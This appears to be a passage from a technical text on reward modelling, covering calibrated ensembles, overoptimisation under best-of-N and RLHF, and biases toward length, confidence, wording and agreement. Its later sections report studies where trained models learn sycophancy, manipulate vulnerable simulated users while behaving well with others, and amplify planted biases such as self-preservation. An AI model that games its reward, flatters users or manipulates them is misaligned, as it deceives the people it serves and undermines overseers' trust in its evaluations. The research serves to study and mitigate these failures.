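Where the rule does apply, it can remove a minority's views. Suppose 95% of people agree about everything and the other 5% hold the opposite view on every pair. With perfect calibration and $\beta = 5$, the threshold is 25%. The minority's function disagrees with a random person 95% of the time, so the rule removes it. Because the group is small, this barely changes the average, adding a squared error of only 0.0025. The effect is the same whether the group's members are malicious or just unusual.

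### Training an ensemble

The practical method adds one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the soft labels.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predictions from the observed splits.
3. Train another reward model on what remains.
4. Choose new weights for all the functions to reduce the total error.
5. Repeat until the error on held-out pairs stops falling.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from existing models instead of people. They compared each ensemble with the best single function, one that always agrees with the majority. Two to four functions were enough to beat it on held-out prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six.

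That benchmark is easy to beat because it predicts that every preference is unanimous. On a pair that splits 60–40, the benchmark's squared error is 0.16, while an ordinary reward model that predicts 55% has an error of 0.0025. The result shows that an ensemble improves on one fixed ranking, but not that the ensemble predicts splits better than a single Bradley–Terry model's probabilities do.

The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another, most of all outside the Reddit data. But they need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of the annotators prefer short recipes and half prefer blunt career advice. Anonymous comparisons don't show whether the two halves are the same people, so an ensemble could give both preferences to the same functions or to different ones and be equally well calibrated.

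The ensemble also does not distinguish indifference from disagreement. Each function must rank one response above the other, so if everyone were indifferent and answered at random, the ensemble would represent them as two groups with opposite preferences.

### Who chooses among the functions

A developer can train a separate policy on each function, and Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting policies. The first is to show the user every policy's answer or merge the answers into one. Merging shifts the choice from the user to whoever designs the merging method.

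The second is to pick the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. This suits a personal assistant, but the developer still decides which policies exist and how to match them to people. Someone whose views fall between two functions, or whose function the developer removed as an outlier, has no good match.

The third is to pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. In the colour example, 60% of requests would get blue and 40% red. Nobody chooses which answer a given request gets, and many users get one they like less. This is close to the random dictatorship described earlier and has the same loss of welfare when there is a clear majority.

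Adding up the functions' scores would produce a single policy again. But calibration depends only on how each function orders the responses, so one function's scores could be a thousand times larger than another's. The developer would have to decide how much weight to give each function's scores.

Proportional representation isn't always desirable. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong medication dosage, a calibrated ensemble gives that error 30% of the weight. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects. The method works best when annotators represent a community and several answers are acceptable.

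Using an ensemble that matches the labels also changes what an attacker can gain. If false labels make up 10% of the data on some subject and always favour the same responses, a single reward model may still rank the honest majority's choice first. The ensemble must give the attacker's preferences about 10% of the weight, so a developer who samples policies at random would give about one user in ten a policy that follows those preferences.

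## Scores for responses unlike the training data

A reward model or an ensemble of them can predict people's choices well on ordinary responses but badly once developers select responses for high scores. RLHF and best-of-N selection both favor responses at the top of the score range, where ordinary test sets have few examples. A response can score that high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

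### Why selection favours overestimates

Suppose the quality of a language model's responses follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is this quality plus an independent random error of the same size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

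$$s \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

A higher score therefore overstates quality by more, but it still indicates a better response. Dividing every score by 2 would make them accurate again.

Now suppose instead that the reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but gives a score of 6 to the other 1%, which share a flaw and are really worth −1. The average results of picking the top-scoring response are:

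| Responses generated | Random errors: score | Random errors: quality | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.7 |

With the rare flaw, picking the highest-scoring of 256 responses gives a worse result than picking one at random, even though the top score keeps rising with the number of responses. Temperature scaling wouldn't change which response scores highest. The problem would barely show up in an ordinary calibration test, because only about 2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the flaw can add at most about 0.02 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

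*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A reward model can be accurate on typical responses from the starting model but not on the ones that best-of-N selects.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out exactly when more selection does harm. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of responses at score percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The average quality of the best of $N$ is

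$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, this average depends more and more on the highest percentiles. At $N = 64$, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that $V(N)$ can fall only if $Q$ turns down somewhere, as it does in the top 1% of the second example. If quality has an upper and a lower limit, the kind of error determines what happens at extreme scores:

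| Errors in the scores | Average quality at extreme scores |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, with somewhat more large errors | Levels off above the overall average |
| Heavy-tailed, with many more very large errors | Falls back to the overall average |
| Normal, but largest on bad responses | Can fall below the overall average |

With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent response, so it is almost no evidence of quality. The quality of the chosen response may start to decline only when there are a great many to choose from. In simulations with up to 512 responses, some heavy-tailed errors caused a clear decline, while with others quality was still improving steadily, though it must eventually decline there too. A test with 32 responses therefore can't show that choosing among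 1,000 is safe.

### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when training or selecting for a higher score eventually lowers quality. To measure it without paying for many human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

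Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 responses and falls to 0.75 with about 22,000. Halving $b$ would double the highest achievable gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

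Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training but didn't overoptimise more. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't change the gold score at a given distance. This result may depend on the training settings.

Methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

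Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to learn how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Their theory treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which only a share $p$ suit a given prompt. The gain is therefore at most

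$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

On this account, developers should let the divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Any further divergence adds nothing that the data can support and risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the trained reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 25% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers also used the gold model to find the best amount of selection, whereas a developer would have to use human judgments.

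These studies compare one reward model with another, and people may disagree with the gold model too. But a gold model can reveal misleading scores, as the clean reward model did in Wu's test with swapped labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to select from up to 405 responses. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave those selections the lowest.

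### How often best-of-N goes wrong

Gui and colleagues also checked real reward models on tasks where a response is objectively right or wrong. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a 2024 benchmark with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairs of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were right at least as often as responses overall. The six exceptions were all in code generation.

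One of these six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, picked correct programs most often when it chose between two. When it chose from 32, the share of correct picks was 5.9 percentage points lower. Three others did worse than random choice however many programs they chose from. With 32 programs, their top-scoring pick was correct 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than a random one. The smallest of these losses came from a model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

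These results are fairly reassuring about light selection, at least outside code. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, which can move a policy much further from its starting model, and about qualities such as tact, for which there is no right answer.

### Length, confidence and wording

Some errors occur because reward models give higher scores to features that often accompany good responses. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model can predict many choices correctly by scoring longer responses higher. In the 2024 study of DPO-like methods, smaller models relied more heavily on length. Correcting for length during training did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

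Stated confidence can mislead a reward model in a similar way. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to score a response higher when it claimed high confidence, whatever its actual quality. Training on these scores can teach a policy to claim 95% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time. One of the paper's fixes adds examples with stated confidence to the reward model's training data. The other changes the reward during RLHF so that claiming high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores better than recent ones.

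Changes in wording that shouldn't matter can also change a score. *reWordBench* (2025) altered benchmark examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning or the correct ranking. All the reward models it tested, which were chosen from the leaders on RewardBench, were brittle under small changes. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the benchmark uses 28 kinds of change, some of which imitate everyday noise and may not preserve the meaning exactly. A changed verdict is therefore not always an error.

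Because a reward model's scores can change with wording, a policy can score higher without producing better content. If ten equally good wordings of an answer have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

The layout of the input can also affect a reward model's scores. Gui and colleagues showed one reward model only the answers to maths problems, without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the model chose among 4 answers and was 6 points lower when it chose among 256. But accuracy did not decline significantly when they kept the usual chat layout and masked the question. The unfamiliar layout may have lowered accuracy more than the missing question did.

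### Overvaluing particular language models

Preferences for many small features can add up to a preference for one language model's style. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models' scores with the ratings that language models had earned from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The scores and ratings mostly agreed, but the reward models greatly overvalued some language models, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. This version sometimes outscored models that Arena voters rated much higher.

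The overvalued language models had all been trained on preferences. Such training may partly teach a model to exploit errors that many reward models share, although shared training data could also explain this pattern.

To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates. One, $P$, comes from the Arena ratings. The other, $\hat P$, is the average probability that the reward model's score gaps imply. Their mismatch degree is

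$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\, 1-P)}.$$

If Arena votes imply that a language model should win 40% of the time but the reward model implies 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.6, or about 0.63. The correction, called CHARM, then works as follows:

1. The overvalued language model and a reference model both answer 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The researchers find the single number that, when added to all the overvalued model's scores, makes the average predicted win rate match the Arena rate.
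3. They relabel each pair according to the adjusted scores.
4. They train the reward model further on these labels.

In the example, the adjustment would be about −1.67 if the score gap were the same on every prompt. When the gaps vary, an answer from the overvalued model keeps its win only if it led by more than the size of the adjustment. Narrow wins therefore become losses whether or not the answer was better, because an overall win rate can't show which individual wins were wrong.

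The researchers corrected five reward models using answers from the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini. They also trained each one on the same pairs without the correction, which shows how much of the gain came from extra training alone. Average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences between responses, was:

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Trained without correction | Trained with correction |
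|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The benefits are small, and Mistral's gain is no larger than it was without the correction. The largest improvement in any category was in Skywork's chat score, which rose from 68.7 to 73.9. After the correction, Skywork's predicted win rates were also closer to the Arena rates for two language models that were not used in it, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402. This suggests the correction changed how the reward model treats features that several language models share.

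Emojis and bold text may be among these features. In Skywork's original labels for the 20,000 pairs, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones. After the correction, they appeared 0.6 times as often. For bold text, the ratio fell from 1.24 to 0.87. But the correction moves wins from one language model to the other, so the ratios would change even if emojis had no effect on Skywork's scores.

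The mismatch also varies a lot by subject. It was 0.89 for factual questions and 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning, so a single adjustment can't fit both. Separate adjustments for each category raised average accuracy by a further 0.9 points. A mismatch can also arise because a reward model's scores are too far apart, even if it doesn't favour a particular style. For example, if the correct gap between scores gives a win rate of 60%, doubling the gap gives 69% and a mismatch of 0.15, which dividing the scores by 2 would remove. This kind of scaling error can't explain cases where the reward model ranks the weaker language model first.

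### When agreement scores well

People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such scores makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over these responses, and $m_0$ its average over the rest, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ the KL coefficient. After ideal training, the share that agrees is

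$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than before exactly when $m_1 > m_0$.

When $\beta$ is large, this comes down to whether agreeing responses have the higher average score. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses agree with a user's mistake, and every response that corrects the mistake scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. Correction has the higher average score, 1 against 0.3, but the result depends on $\beta$:

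| KL coefficient | Responses that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% |

A developer who tested only light training would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 responses to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The language model was instructed to agree or correct, so its responses may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

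The paper traces the problem to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing responses get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds of people preferring the agreeing response are positive on average. The researchers conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. That would make ordinary users' votes a riskier source of labels than independent annotators, but the researchers did not test this.

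A policy can also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal this behaviour. Filtering the training data with a language model judge helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

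### When the policy shapes its own labels

Annotators can choose only among the responses they see, which the policy usually generates. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can spread a bias that no annotator likes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, whenever a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a helpful response that mentioned AI, often for no good reason, or a poor response that did not.

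GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the best response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. But when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time.

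Suppose every good response in the training data mentions AI and no poor one does. The labels then can't show whether raters preferred the quality or the mention. A reward model that gives 2 points for quality and none for the mention fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives 1 point for each.

RLHF and DPO each raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. With best-of-N selection, the share rose from 20% for a single response to 60% for the best of 16. Best-of-N also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and attempts at self-preservation. The trigger phrase was not necessary, since a model that mixed quality and bias on all prompts went from 45% to 97%.

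Best-of-N selection can increase a bias even when the reward model doesn't favor it. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that score responses mentioning AI lower than otherwise similar ones that don't, and selection still increased the bias toward mentioning AI. The reward models correctly gave the better responses higher scores, but those responses were also the biased ones. When the researchers made biased and unbiased responses about equally good, the bias didn't grow.

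The biased labels can also affect other policies. When two clean models were trained against a reward model fitted to these labels, the rate at which they mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Mixing just 5% biased pairs into ordinary data was enough to make a reward model amplify the bias.

"Tampering" requires only a link between quality and some unwanted feature in the policy's own responses, so it can happen without intent. The researchers created that link on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one this strong.

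### What repairs can fix

An ensemble of reward models can protect against errors that its members don't share. Suppose each of three reward models overrates its own random 1% of responses, and developers judge each response by its lowest score. That score would be too high only if all three models overrated the same response, which would happen for one response in a million. If the models had all learned the same flaw from the same labels, it would happen for 1% of responses. Developers can also use disagreement among the members as a sign of uncertainty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation.

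Hahm and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models, and the bias again rose to 100%. Two other robust methods, InfoRM and RRM, held the bias to 59% and 67%, but they also prevented much of the improvement in quality. Their policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for WARM.

Developers can instead leave the reward model unchanged and select responses more cautiously. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N with a single reward model, using pessimism, which penalizes responses whose scores are uncertain. A simpler option is to limit how many responses the reward model chooses among. Gui and colleagues set these limits on half of their data and tested them on the other half. In the six problem cases, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always choosing among 32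 responses. Setting the limits requires responses whose true quality is known.

Because the policy no longer writes like the model that produced the original comparisons, developers collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and refit the reward model. In the rare-flaw example, flawed responses would soon dominate the new comparisons, and annotators would reject them. In the tampering experiment, refitting didn't slow the growth of the bias until the fourth round of training and largely stopped it in the fifth, but quality then improved more slowly too. By that stage nearly all the new responses mentioned AI, so most new pairs did not further increase the reward for mentioning it. Adding good responses that don't mention AI, perhaps written by another model or edited by a person, would more directly separate quality from the mention of AI.

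In adversarial training, developers look for bad responses that score well and add them to the training data as the rejected responses in preference pairs. CHARM is a mild form of this, in which the bad examples come from the language model whose responses were overvalued. Its modest gains suggest that one source of bad examples isn't enough. *reWordBench* took a related approach, adding a training term that made scores more consistent when the wording changed. The resulting reward models also led to better outputs, according to language model judges.

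None of these methods removes the annotators' own biases. If annotators prefer agreement, new labels will also favour it, and every member of an ensemble will learn that preference. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, when that is positive. In the earlier example with a KL coefficient of 0.5, a penalty of about 0.86 points brings agreement back from 58% to the original 20%. Developers need to detect both that the user is wrong and that the response agrees, and a policy trained against the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.
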